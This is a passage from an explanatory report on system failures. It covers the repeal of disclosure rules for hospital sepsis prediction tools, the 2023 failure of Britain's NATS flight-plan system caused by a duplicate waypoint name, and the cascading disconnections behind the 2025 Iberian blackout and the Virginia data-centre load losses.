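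Many sepsis tools, including Epic's, came into use without FDA review because their makers treated them as general decision support, according to MedCity News (2026). The FDA said in 2022 that software giving a risk score for a condition should count as a device, four years after Epic's model went on the market. The first sepsis tool the agency authorised, the Sepsis ImmunoScore from the Chicago company Prenosis, uses 22 measurements to estimate the risk of sepsis within 24 hours, according to MedTech Dive. In April 2026 the agency cleared a product from a second company, Bayesian Health, that monitors patients continuously (FDA, 2026). Bayesian Health's founder told MedCity News that the company had spent years working with the agency on definitions of sepsis, tests in different hospitals, the risks of missed cases and alert fatigue, and monitoring after release. Hospitals using Epic's first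 version had lacked reliable information on these matters.

The guidance is not legally binding, and a hospital cannot tell from it whether a particular product works. Hospitals have relied on a separate disclosure rule to judge that.

### The disclosure rule and its repeal

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), another federal agency, certifies health-record software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so ONC's conditions apply to nearly every supplier. Its HTI-1 rule required suppliers to disclose facts about any predictive tool they provided with certified software. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), suppliers had until 31 December 2024 to comply and had to give users access to the information, in plain language, from within the software.

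The rule listed 31 items to disclose, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). They included who had built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed, and how the developer had tested it and would maintain it. People in the field call such a disclosure a model card, and the California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

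In December 2025, less than a year after the deadline, ONC proposed to remove the model card requirements. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the agency argued that nobody had demonstrated their clinical usefulness and that removing them fit the White House's policy of deregulating AI. California's attorney general wrote to the agency about the proposal in February 2026.

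ONC announced the final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. It was less sweeping than the proposal (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*). The agency had planned to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria but dropped 14 and revised seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The final rule removed the model cards, and *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists this among the measures that the government expects to save $1.55 billion in total. Developers also no longer have to manage the risks of these tools as a condition of certification. Most of the rule takes effect at the end of December 2026, and some parts on 1 January 2027, according to its text, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026).

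The history of the Epic model gives some support to each side. Epic gave hospitals an information sheet with performance figures, and hundreds of them adopted a model that performed much worse than those figures when it was tested in Michigan. A label that repeats the developer's own results can therefore mislead. But the HTI-1 list also covered how the developer had tested the tool and on whom, and Epic's evaluation differed from Michigan's on these points. The published range of 0.76 to 0.83 also gave the Michigan researchers a claim to check. Neither the old rule nor the new one requires anyone to collect results across hospitals, which would be the easiest way to detect a weakness in a shared model. Once HTI-5 takes effect, hospitals that want the information on the model card will have to ask the supplier for it, and those with enough bargaining power can make it a condition of the contract.

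## The failure of Britain's flight-plan system in August 2023

At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, a bank holiday Monday, the program that prepares flight plans for Britain's air traffic controllers stopped working. Radar and radio kept working, and nobody reported a safety incident as a result. But NATS, the company that controls most of the traffic over the UK, had to restrict flights for seven hours, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers. The program followed fixed rules and used no machine learning.

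NATS (2023) published a preliminary report a week later, followed by a longer final one. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates NATS, appointed an independent panel, whose findings appear in the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

### What the flight-plan system does

An airline that wants to fly through controlled airspace must file a plan giving the aircraft's type, speed and route. In Europe the plan goes to Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across the continent. Eurocontrol converts it to a European format, adds waypoints (named positions along the route) and sends it to each country on the way.

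In Britain, a message switch called AMS-UK receives the plan about four hours before the aircraft is due. It passes the plan to a program called FPRSA-R at NATS's control centre in Swanwick, Hampshire. FPRSA-R extracts the part of the route that lies in UK airspace and translates it for an older system, the National Airspace System (NAS). NAS displays this information to the right controllers at the right time, so that they can identify aircraft and see where they are going. Frequentis Comsoft supplied both AMS-UK and FPRSA-R. By August 2023 FPRSA-R had been in service for almost five years and had processed more than 15 million plans.

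### One flight plan and two places called DVL

The plan that arrived at 08:32 was a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. The message contained the route in two forms. One was the airline's own plan, which for some stretches named only an airway and the points at its ends. The other was Eurocontrol's list of all the waypoints along the route.

FPRSA-R used the longer list to find where the aircraft would enter and leave UK airspace. It then looked for the same two points in the airline's plan, so that it could extract everything between them.

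| Waypoint in Eurocontrol's list | Position | Did the airline's plan name it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DVL | Devils Lake, North Dakota | Yes |
| APSOV | Entry to UK airspace | Yes |
| SITET | Exit from UK airspace | No |
| ETRAT | First point after the exit | No |
| DVL | Deauville, France, the second point after the exit | No, but the same three letters appeared for Devils Lake |

The airline's plan did not name the exit point, SITET, because it gave only the airway across the Channel. Flight plans do not have to name an exit point, so the program was designed to search for the next waypoint beyond it, and then the one after that. The next waypoint, ETRAT, was also missing. The program then searched for DVL, the code for Deauville, but found the DVL that stands for Devils Lake, about 4,000 nautical miles away. According to this result, the aircraft would leave British airspace hours before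 entering it.

The program could not extract a route between those two points, so it raised a critical exception, an error after which a program cannot safely continue. It then disconnected itself from NAS and went into maintenance mode.

More than 3,000 waypoints share a name with another, according to the CAA. International standards reduce the risk of confusion by keeping duplicates far apart. The distance helps pilots and route planners tell them apart, but it did not prevent this failure because FPRSA-R compared waypoints by name, not position. NATS identified six conditions that all had to be present for the failure to occur. The same flight had previously operated without trouble on slightly different tracks.

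A simple rule to ignore any waypoint before the entry to UK airspace would have prevented the error. NATS had described this logic in a design document, but Frequentis Comsoft left it out of the code. NATS tested the system with large volumes of real and simulated plans, but none had this combination of features.

### Why the backup stopped as well

NATS had a second copy of FPRSA-R on separate hardware in another room, with its own power supply and data feed. It took over immediately, received the same message, ran the same code and stopped. Both systems had stopped less than 20 seconds after the plan arrived.

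This was a common-mode failure. More identical backups would not have prevented it, because a message that always stops the code will stop every machine that runs it. NATS and Frequentis Comsoft told the panel that the backup was mainly for hardware faults and broken connections, for which an identical copy is adequate. FirstEnergy's backup server had a similar limitation in 2003, because it took over the stalled alarm program along with everything else.

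Two independently written versions of the software might not have shared the error. NATS uses different software in the main and backup versions of its most safety-critical systems, such as radio and radar, but said the cost of developing and checking a second version was the main obstacle to doing so elsewhere. Neither NATS nor Frequentis Comsoft knew of any air traffic provider that used two versions for flight plans. A cheaper safeguard would have been to keep a message that had just stopped the main system from reaching the backup. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have ensured this.

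### Stopping as a safety measure

The program shut down because its designers had made it stop when it could not produce a reliable route. A wrong route on a controller's screen could put aircraft in danger.

NATS also defended the decision to stop all processing instead of skipping the faulty plan. If the program discarded a plan, a controller might later receive a call from an aircraft that was missing from the system. Later messages amend earlier ones, so losing one could corrupt others. The program also had no way to determine whether the problem affected one plan or many. The CAA's panel accepted that safety came first but thought the system should have been able to set the plan aside and continue.

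Evidence that emerged after the panel finished its report supports the panel's view. In June 2024 a NATS engineer ran the Los Angeles plan through the original 2018 version of the software in a simulator. That version made the same mistake when searching for the exit point, but a separate check caught the nonsensical result. The software then sent the plan to staff for manual entry and went on processing the others. Frequentis Comsoft had dropped the check in 2021, when it rewrote much of the code to allow for new routes in the upper airspace controlled from Prestwick in Scotland. For about three years, therefore, NATS had a program that could handle such a plan safely, but it knew neither that the check existed nor that it was later dropped.

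### How a safe shutdown disrupted the country

Controllers still had flight data after 08:32 because NAS stores the next four hours of it. But the stored data became less accurate as aircraft changed their routes, speeds and departure times. Staff had to enter these changes and any new plans by hand.

Staff entering plans by hand could process about 60 an hour, whereas the automatic system typically handled 700 to 800 in a busy hour. At those rates, the backlog would grow by more than 600 plans an hour. Swanwick had seven terminals for manual entry, but all the incoming plans came out of a single printer, in a format that staff had to translate. Prestwick had two more terminals, but its staff were trained only to make small amendments.

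NATS argued that storing more than four hours of data would have made little difference, because after about two hours staff would be unable to enter changes by hand as fast as they arrived. It estimated that reaching 80% of the automatic system's capacity by hand in the busiest seven months would require about 200 more staff and cost £10.75 million a year. The panel agreed that this was not worthwhile.

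NATS therefore had to reduce traffic. Air traffic authorities commonly do this by holding aircraft at their departure airports, as American authorities did in the 2026 ground stop covered in a later section. The first limit, from 11:00, was 360 flights an hour across the UK, or about 75% of expected demand. The limit fell to 60 at 12:30 and 30 at 13:00. These limits applied only to departures from Europe and neighbouring countries, because the system for restricting departures does not cover airports elsewhere. Most eastbound transatlantic flights were already in the air anyway. NATS staff identified another 365 flights that could safely go ahead despite the limits. That day, 5,592 flights operated in UK airspace, about a quarter fewer than NATS had forecast.

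The limits kept aircraft safe but shifted the disruption to the airports. NATS could not say how long the failure would last, so airlines had to choose between waiting and cancelling. At around 12:30 Gatwick asked airlines to cancel 80% of their flights, and fifteen minutes later Heathrow asked them to cancel British, Irish and European flights until 18:00. The airspace had spare capacity when NATS removed the last limits at 18:03, but at 20:30 controllers expected only four arrivals an hour at Gatwick instead of the usual 20 or so.

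Cancelled flights left aircraft and crews in the wrong places, and some crews reached the end of their permitted hours. Seats on later flights sold out quickly because it was a holiday weekend. Some passengers did not complete their journeys until the following weekend, and some had packed their medicines in suitcases they could no longer reach. The CAA estimates that cancellations affected about 300,000 people, delays of more than three hours another 95,000, and shorter delays at least 300,000 more.

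The slack that Dulac and colleagues had pointed to in air traffic control protected the aircraft on 28 August. The airlines' schedules had much less slack, so a fault that NATS fixed in six hours disrupted travel for most of a week.

### What the engineers could see

NATS had four levels of technical support: general engineers on site at all hours, specialists in a few systems, design experts, and the manufacturer. The specialist was on call at home because of the bank holiday.

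| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 08:32 | Both systems stop, and the engineers on site receive alerts |
| 08:59 | They try restarting the software, which fails |
| 09:06 | They call the specialist, who guides them remotely |
| 10:12 | The specialist agrees to come in, because the engineers on site are not authorised to carry out a full restart of the hardware |
| 11:47 | He arrives after a journey through heavy traffic |
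| 11:53 | NATS contacts its design expert, and 35 minutes of full restarts begin, also without success |
| 12:26 | The team requests more detailed logs |
| 12:39 | The design expert calls Frequentis Comsoft |
| 12:58 | The manufacturer tells the AMS-UK operator how to isolate the message |
| 13:26 | FPRSA-R processes a batch of test plans |
| 14:27 | Automatic processing resumes |

The first log entry recorded when FPRSA-R had gone into maintenance mode, but not why, and it did not identify a flight plan. The engineers tried restarting the program, but each time it shut down again because of the way FPRSA-R interacted with AMS-UK.

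AMS-UK's operator had correctly set up a "pause" queue, which kept new plans from reaching FPRSA-R. But the Los Angeles plan was already in AMS-UK's "pending" queue, which sent messages automatically whenever a connection was available and removed each one only when FPRSA-R confirmed processing it. Both systems were working as designed, but together they formed a feedback loop in which every restart restored the connection, AMS-UK sent the plan again, and FPRSA-R stopped before it could confirm anything.

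The engineers believed that AMS-UK was sending nothing, so they ruled out a single bad flight plan and looked for a more complicated fault inside FPRSA-R, as NATS later acknowledged. They did not request the detailed FPRSA-R logs, which contained the evidence they needed, until almost four hours after the failure. NATS's design expert found the error message there but had never seen it before. The manufacturer's engineers could tell from the same logs that one message was arriving repeatedly, and they knew how the two systems worked together. They had a remedy within about 20 minutes, before anyone understood why the plan had stopped the program.

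Other problems slowed the work. The central monitoring tool could not control FPRSA-R while both servers were in maintenance mode. During the recovery, a server rejected the specialist's correct password because the password database was on the other server, which contributed to a 26-minute delay. No single document listed the suppliers' support contracts and contact details. NATS, which has about 270 systems, reported that keeping an up-to-date map of how they fit together was "effectively impossible". NATS classed this as a minor finding, but the panel called it major.

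NATS calculated that even without the specialist's 95-minute journey, the same steps would have produced a solution only at about 11:23, too late to avoid the first restrictions. But this assumes that the engineers would still have gone through every level of support in turn. If they had called the manufacturer at 09:30 and recovery had then taken an hour and 48 minutes, as it actually did, automatic processing would have resumed at about 11:20, more than an hour before the limit fell to 60 flights. Recovery might have taken somewhat longer, since the checks NATS made before calling had allowed the manufacturer to rule out several possible causes.

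Airlines and airports knew even less. NATS told Eurocontrol about the restrictions at 10:43 and held its first conference call with airlines at 11:47, more than three hours after the failure. Some regional airports learned of it from BBC News. NATS worried that early warnings about faults it might soon fix would cause more disruption than they prevented, but most airlines and airports told the panel they would rather have had the warning.

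### Was the software really opaque?

One could object that opacity had little to do with this failure. The program consisted of readable rules, and a programmer with the source code could have traced the Los Angeles plan through it line by line. On this view, NATS had too few experts on duty and called its supplier too late, so the remedy is better rosters and a better contract.

The objection is right about the remedy. If a learned model had failed in this way, its manufacturer might not have been able to explain the error either, so calling the manufacturer earlier might have achieved less. But whether a system is opaque depends on who is trying to understand it and how much time they have. On 28 August the engineers at Swanwick did not know which messages were in the pending queue, what rule had stopped the program, or how the two systems were interacting. They did not know because of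 the contracts and rosters, which therefore helped to create the opacity.

After the failure, NATS's investigators relied on the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, to trace the error. Frequentis Comsoft told them that it dated from the 2018 code. The faulty search did date from then, but this explanation left out the check that had disappeared in 2021. NATS discovered the missing check nearly ten months after the failure, by testing the old version. It maintained that it was not responsible for inspecting a supplier's code. The CAA's panel thought this reasonable, but wanted NATS to review how it makes sure that suppliers test their software properly.

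### Recommendations and progress

The CAA had not audited the original FPRSA-R software or the 2021 rewrite because it judged that neither was likely to create a significant safety risk. That judgement proved correct, since no aircraft came to harm. But the CAA chose systems for audit mainly on safety grounds and gave little weight to how much a safe failure might reduce the number of flights.

NATS quickly added a filter for similar plans and installed a permanent fix in September 2023. The panel made 34 recommendations, and the CAA's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL's August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025) gives their status as of December 2025.

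| Main recommendation | Status in December 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| NATS should keep as much airspace capacity as possible during a failure | Open, with the CAA asking for more evidence |
| NATS should match the engineers on site to the level of traffic | Complete, after changes to job roles and incident command |
| NATS should review its software checks and its use of diverse software | Complete, with the CAA monitoring changes to the checks |
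| NATS should warn airlines and airports earlier | Complete, with a revised policy |
| The industry should rehearse major failures regularly | First exercise in February 2025, with more planned each year |
| The CAA should consider lost capacity when choosing systems to audit | "Embedded", but the CAA still had specialist posts to fill |
| The CAA should strengthen NATS's financial incentives | "Embedded", with a decision due in 2028 |
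| The government should give the CAA stronger powers to protect passengers | "Embedded", but dependent on new legislation |

The CAA marked only 13 of the 34 recommendations as wholly complete. It reported that 32 were closed or integrated into its normal work and the government's plans, but that figure overstates progress because several of those it called "embedded" were still intentions.

### Who should pay?

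Early press reports put the cost to airlines at more than £100 million, according to iTnews' *Duplicate waypoint name caused UK air traffic outage*. The panel later estimated the cost at about £65 million, based on figures from the airlines most affected, and at £75 million to £100 million for everyone. NATS expected a penalty of about £1.8 million for missing its performance targets.

British law required airlines to find passengers other flights and provide meals and hotels, even though the airlines had not caused the failure. Passengers could not claim the usual fixed compensation because the failure counted as an "extraordinary circumstance". Many also had expenses or lost earnings that nobody compensated them for.

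NATS argued that making it liable for such costs might discourage it from restricting traffic when safety required. The panel disagreed, because the company's culture, its licence and the law all firmly establish the priority of safety. But it did not recommend full liability, which could be out of proportion to NATS's revenue and would probably raise its charges to airlines. It instead proposed stronger financial incentives, citing the example of offshore electricity cables, whose owners can lose up to 10% of a year's revenue for each of five years after a long outage.

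The present penalties give NATS little financial reason to prevent a rare but very costly failure. NATS estimated that having specialists on site at all times would cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. That would be worthwhile for the country as a whole if it prevented one failure on this scale every four to nine years. But NATS would pay for the specialists, while airlines and passengers would receive most of the benefit. The panel favoured having specialists on site only during the busy summer months, which would cost less. It also wanted the CAA to look for ways to count cancellations, because the existing measure covers only minutes of delay, and a cancelled flight adds none.

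### The radar failure of July 2025

On 30 July 2025 a radar-related fault at Swanwick forced NATS to limit traffic again, for about 20 minutes, according to CIR Magazine's *Airlines demand answers over air traffic control outage*. Airlines cancelled 84 departures and 71 arrivals, Insurance Journal's *UK Air-Traffic Outage Caused by Radar Canceled 150 Flights* (2025) reported. NATS said it had solved the problem by quickly switching to the backup, and the transport secretary called the incident an "isolated event" (Topham, 2025, *Air traffic control failure an isolated incident, says UK minister after meeting*).

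The CAA concluded that NATS's response had prevented a repeat of the 2023 disruption, but that there was room for improvement. NATS does not appear to have published a technical investigation, so the cause of the fault remains unclear to outsiders. The backup may have worked because NATS uses different software in its main and backup radar systems. It could also have worked because the fault was in the hardware, since even an identical backup can take over from a broken machine.

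## Equipment that disconnects itself from the grid: Spain in 2025 and Virginia from 2024 to 2026

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power after solar and wind plants disconnected themselves because the voltage was too high. On 22 July 2026, data centres in northern Virginia drawing about 3,800 megawatts disconnected from the grid within two minutes of a single line failing, but Virginia kept its power. In both places, owners had chosen similar settings that disconnected their equipment before a disturbance could damage or interrupt it, and the grid operator did not know how much generation or demand would disconnect at once. The controls followed fixed rules and used no machine learning, although some of the data centres train and run AI models.

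### Voltage, frequency and reactive power

The generators on an interconnected grid turn in step, and frequency measures their common speed. European grids run at 50 hertz and North American ones at 60. Frequency rises when generators produce more power than customers use and falls when they produce less. It is nearly the same everywhere on the grid, so it shows whether supply matches demand across the whole system.

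Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current, and it differs from place to place. Low voltage can stall motors and shut down computers, while high voltage can damage insulation and electronics.

On a transmission grid, voltage depends largely on reactive power. Lines, motors and transformers store a little energy in electric and magnetic fields during each cycle of the current and then give it back. This back-and-forth flow is reactive power, measured in megavars. It does no useful work, but supplying it raises the local voltage and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A line does both, and the net amount it supplies is roughly

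*Q* = *BV*² − *XI*²,

where *V* is the voltage, *I* is the current, and *B* and *X* are fixed properties of the line. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power. A lightly loaded one supplies it, so voltage tends to rise when lines carry less power. Operators can then connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, or disconnect capacitor banks, which supply it. Generators can do either job if they have suitable controls.

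A protective setting usually combines a threshold with a delay. For example, a solar plant might disconnect if the voltage stays above 110% of normal for one second. A cautious setting reduces ride-through, the ability of equipment to stay connected during a brief voltage or frequency disturbance. Voltage is nearly the same at neighbouring plants, so similar settings make them disconnect together, which is a common-mode failure. Their disconnection then changes the voltage for the remaining equipment, which can start a cascade.

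### How Spain lost its margin

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 was the most severe in Europe for more than 20 years and the first there to result from excessive voltage. A panel of 49 experts from European grid operators and regulators investigated it. *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, summarises the panel's final report.

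The voltage had been varying noticeably since 10:30. Shortly after noon, power and voltage oscillated twice, for a few minutes each time. In the second oscillation, the Iberian grid swung against the rest of the continental grid. The Spanish and French operators followed their agreed procedure, which included reducing Spain's exports to France and connecting more lines in parallel. This stopped the oscillations but left each line carrying less power, so the voltage rose, though it stayed within the permitted range.

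The oscillations had also pulled the voltage down at times, so operators had disconnected some shunt reactors. They had not reconnected all of them by 12:32, when about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use. Staff switched each reactor by hand, which took time.

Spain also had a smaller safety margin than Portugal. On the main 400-kilovolt network, the upper limit for normal operation was 435 kilovolts in Spain and 420 in Portugal. Plants were generally expected to tolerate up to 440 kilovolts, so the voltage in Spain could be within the normal limit and only five kilovolts below the level at which plants were allowed to disconnect.

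| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises quickly, and small generators begin to disconnect |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer in Granada trips, removing 355 MW of wind and solar power |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz producing 727 MW disconnect |
| 12:33:17 | Solar and wind plants in five provinces producing 928 MW disconnect |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe |
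| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The three large losses came to about 2,000 megawatts. Continental Europe keeps enough reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3,000, so the missing power alone should have been manageable. But when the plants disconnected, they also stopped absorbing reactive power and left the lines more lightly loaded. Both effects raised the voltage, which caused more plants to disconnect.

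The automatic defences were designed for drops in frequency, when they cut off customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. They worked in both countries, but cutting off customers does not lower an excessive voltage and can raise it further by reducing the load on the lines.

The Granada trip and the separation from France were 24 seconds apart, and less than 90 seconds passed between the start of the rapid voltage rise and the blackout. Operators had no realistic chance to intervene in that time. Their last useful opportunity came before 12:32, while the voltage was still within its limits.

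Restoration took much longer. Spain began to receive power from France at 12:44 and from Morocco at 13:04, and hydroelectric plants that could start without outside power re-energised other parts of the grid. Portugal at first relied on two of its own plants that could start unaided, one hydroelectric and one gas-fired, but they succeeded only in the late afternoon. Its transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 the next morning, and Spain's at about 04:00. The panel recommended better testing of plants that can start unaided and better communication during restoration.

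### Why the plants could not hold the voltage down

Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, absorbing reactive power in constant proportion to their output. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant producing 100 megawatts absorbs about 20 megavars. It still absorbs 20 if the voltage rises, and only 10 if its output falls to 50 megawatts, even if the grid needs more. Some plants could also change their output almost instantly, which changed the voltage about as abruptly as switching large grid equipment on or off.

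A plant with voltage control would have absorbed more reactive power as the voltage rose. Modern inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels and most wind turbines to the grid, can do this, but Spanish rules had not required it.

Conventional plants, such as gas and nuclear stations, were supposed to help control voltage. Spanish rules required each one to meet a reactive power target at least 75% of the time. The rules did not specify how quickly a plant should respond, and there was no financial consequence for missing the target. Some plants fell short of it. Even a plant that complied fully could have been off target when its help was needed.

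### Trips below the permitted limit

Some plants disconnected while the voltage on the transmission grid was still acceptable. According to the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, the voltage on the grid side of the Granada transformer was about 418 kilovolts when the transformer tripped, well below the limit.

One explanation is that a plant's protection often measures the voltage on the plant's own side of a transformer. Several plants may share a small private network behind one connection point, and the transformer adjusts its ratio slowly. When the grid voltage rises quickly, the voltage in the private network can therefore exceed its threshold while the voltage in the public grid remains below its own. The panel found that voltage control in some of these private networks did not suit the needs of the grid, and that many protective settings either broke the requirements or were legal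 but unhelpful to the system.

Red Eléctrica could not tell from its control room which plants would disconnect or at what voltage. It knew even less about generators smaller than one megawatt, such as rooftop solar panels. When these disconnect, the grid operator sees only a rise in demand, because the houses they supplied start drawing power from the grid. ENTSO-E could only estimate how much of this generation was lost before the blackout, based partly on a single inverter manufacturer's records of its own devices. The panel had already reported in October 2025 that it was hard to obtain complete, good-quality records from generators and distribution companies.

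### The argument over blame

In its own report, published in June 2025, the Spanish government concluded that Red Eléctrica had scheduled too few conventional plants to control the voltage and had not replaced one that became unavailable the evening before. It also found that conventional plants had absorbed less reactive power than they should have, although Spain paid them to absorb it, and that some generators had disconnected improperly.

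Red Eléctrica denied that its planning was at fault and argued that the voltage would have stayed under control if the conventional plants had met their obligations. Aelec, an association whose members include the large generators Iberdrola and Endesa, replied that their plants had followed the rules. It held Red Eléctrica responsible because only that company could see the whole grid and had the authority to schedule more plants.

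The European panel did not assign liability, and its findings partly support each side. Some conventional plants did miss their targets, as Red Eléctrica said. But Red Eléctrica switched its reactors by hand and ran the grid close to the trip limit, so it depended heavily on everyone else performing well. The rules, which the companies did not write, also contributed. They let plants earn money for voltage control without responding quickly, and they kept most wind and solar plants from providing it at all.

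Plants running at a fixed power factor were a large part of the problem, but mainly because of how they were set up, so it is hard to blame the blackout simply on renewable energy. ENTSO-E says the technology for the solutions can already be deployed. In June 2025 Spain's regulator, the CNMC, approved a rule that allows renewable plants to regulate voltage continuously. In the meantime, Red Eléctrica kept more gas plants running, which was safer but more expensive.

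### Virginia: three dips in a minute

The equipment that disconnected in Spain was producing power, whereas in northern Virginia it was consuming power. Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres. Its local utility is Dominion Energy, and PJM coordinates the wider grid.

At about 19:00 on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Protective relays disconnected the line within a few hundredths of a second, as they should. Most short circuits on overhead lines are brief, so utilities set their equipment to reconnect a line automatically. This fault was permanent, so each attempt to reconnect, from one end of the line or the other, caused another short circuit and another dip in the voltage.

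| Dip | Seconds after the first | Duration in milliseconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 |

During these dips the voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. About 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared, all of it from data centres. The data centres' own controls had moved them to backup power. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* established that no utility equipment had disconnected them.

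Data centres have an uninterruptible power supply, which takes over as soon as the grid voltage falls. In the most common designs, batteries power the computers during the dip and the building returns to the grid a moment later. Another design uses a flywheel and a diesel engine, and the building usually stays off the grid until someone reconnects it by hand.

Many sites also had a control that counted dips. After a set number within a set time, typically three in one minute, it moved the building to backup power until staff switched it back. *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (Bauer, 2025), a presentation by a NERC engineer, calls this the "3 strikes you're out" approach. The rule makes sense for a single building, because three dips in a minute suggest an unreliable supply, and batteries meant to last only a few minutes should not have to cover repeated interruptions.

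When the third dip came, sixteen seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts left the grid and did not return for hours. The line's reconnection sequence and the counters had each worked as designed, but nobody had considered them together. The utility did not know about the counters, and a data-centre owner had no particular reason to know how the utility reconnected its lines.

Longer delays on the utility's side might also help. If the utility had set each end of the line to wait slightly more than a minute between its later attempts, no one-minute period would have contained more than two dips, and a typical counter would not have acted. But customers who depend on a line would then wait longer for power to return after an ordinary lightning strike. NERC advises utilities to consider sensitive customers when setting these sequences but does not prescribe a delay.

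The consequences in 2024 were mild. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and returned to normal in about four minutes. Voltage reached 107% of normal, and operators disconnected capacitor banks to lower it. NERC was more concerned that operators had not anticipated the loss. Planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for so many customers disconnecting at once. A similar event in the same area on 17 February 2025 also removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand.

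### The loss of 22 July 2026

The largest event so far began at 07:56 on 22 July 2026, when part of a conductor pulled out of its fitting on another 230-kilovolt line. Badly tightened bolts had apparently made the fitting overheat, according to Dominion. McLaughlin (2026) reported that day, in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*, that the disturbance was noticeable from Washington to Chicago. Early accounts put the loss at more than 3,000 megawatts. Two weeks later, PJM and Dominion raised the figure to about 3,800 in a joint presentation, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026).

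| Time | Event, according to Dominion's preliminary findings |
| --- | --- |
| 07:56:09 | The line disconnects, reconnects at once and disconnects again |
| 07:56:25 and 07:56:30 | Each end of the line tries again and fails |
| 07:56:33 | Data centres drawing 2,970 MW leave the grid |
| 07:57:25 and 07:57:30 | The last attempts fail, and the line stays out of service |
| 07:57:40 | Data centres drawing another 1,099 MW leave |
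| 07:57:40 to 07:58:14 | Three capacitor banks disconnect |
| 07:59:05 and 07:59:55 | Two reactors connect to lower the voltage |

More than a fifth of Dominion's demand disappeared. Frequency across the eastern grid rose to 60.092 hertz, and PJM's exports to its neighbours rose from about 2,100 to 5,300 megawatts in half a minute as they absorbed the surplus power. PJM ordered generators to reduce their output and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, while the rules allow thirty. Dominion said customers had returned to the grid within half an hour.

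According to PJM, the first wave of disconnections raised the voltage, and the high voltage caused a second wave of data centres to disconnect. If so, this was the same mechanism that brought down the Spanish grid, except that here it stopped after the second wave.

This explanation is plausible, but the preliminary evidence for it is not conclusive. The second wave came ten seconds after the last attempt to reconnect the line, so some data centres may have been reacting to another dip. The figures also do not match exactly. The two waves add up to almost 4,070 megawatts, more than either company's total. PJM's data show nearly the whole drop by 07:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion's second wave. Some load may have come back between the waves, or the clocks and measuring intervals may have differed. PJM attributed the whole event to poor ride-through, but the preliminary findings do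 not include the number of sites that used dip counters. Dominion planned to complete a formal analysis of the failed equipment in September 2026.

Virginia was in a better position than Spain to stop the rise in voltage. Capacitor banks disconnected automatically when the voltage became too high, and operators then added reactors. Generators with automatic voltage regulators also responded within moments, and one nearby plant absorbed 266 megavars. The Spanish grid had too little of this fast response. The Virginia data centres also accounted for less than 4% of PJM's demand, and PJM belongs to a much larger interconnected grid.

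That margin may shrink. The loss in 2026 was two and a half times the loss in 2024, and frequency rose about twice as far. Dominion's two largest clusters of data centres can draw up to about 6,400 megawatts if both peak at the same time, so a loss greater than 3,800 megawatts is possible, and the companies are still building more data centres. Voltage is probably the more pressing danger, since it depends on local conditions and can rise to harmful levels while the frequency of the whole grid is still acceptable.

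### The case for disconnecting

POWER Magazine wrote that, seen from inside the data centre, the switch to backup power was "a clean success". A data centre's power system is meant to keep the computers running, and it did. Hospitals, banks and emergency services may depend on those computers, so an interruption could also harm the public.

The dips were too severe for computers to withstand unaided. Under a widely used guideline from the Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade association, equipment need only tolerate a complete loss of voltage for 20 milliseconds, or a fall to 70% of normal for half a second. In the 2024 dips, voltage fell to 40% of normal or lower for at least 42 milliseconds. Cooling equipment is also sensitive to voltage, and computers overheat quickly without cooling. Data-centre owners could also point out that they did not cause the original faults,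 and that the 2026 incident apparently started with Dominion's bolts.

These arguments strongly support disconnecting for the first second of a voltage dip, but they do much less to justify staying disconnected for half an hour or several hours. A battery can protect the computers during the dip and return the building to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, as many battery systems already do. The long disconnection causes most of the harm to the grid, and it often results from a counter or a manual switch. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, acknowledged that the sites were sensitive but said, "we feel they are disconnecting too early".

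An owner who reconnects to the grid too soon after repeated dips may need the batteries again before they have recharged. An owner who takes this risk alone gains little, because one site barely affects the grid and its own customers bear any interruption. The trading firms that paused their programs in the flash crash were in a similar position. Each owner's caution is reasonable, so a common rule is the obvious way to get them all to accept a small extra risk.

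PJM has faced this problem before with wind and solar plants, which used to disconnect during minor disturbances because their owners or manufacturers had chosen narrow settings. In 2019, PJM and its members approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for these plants.

### What the utilities did not know

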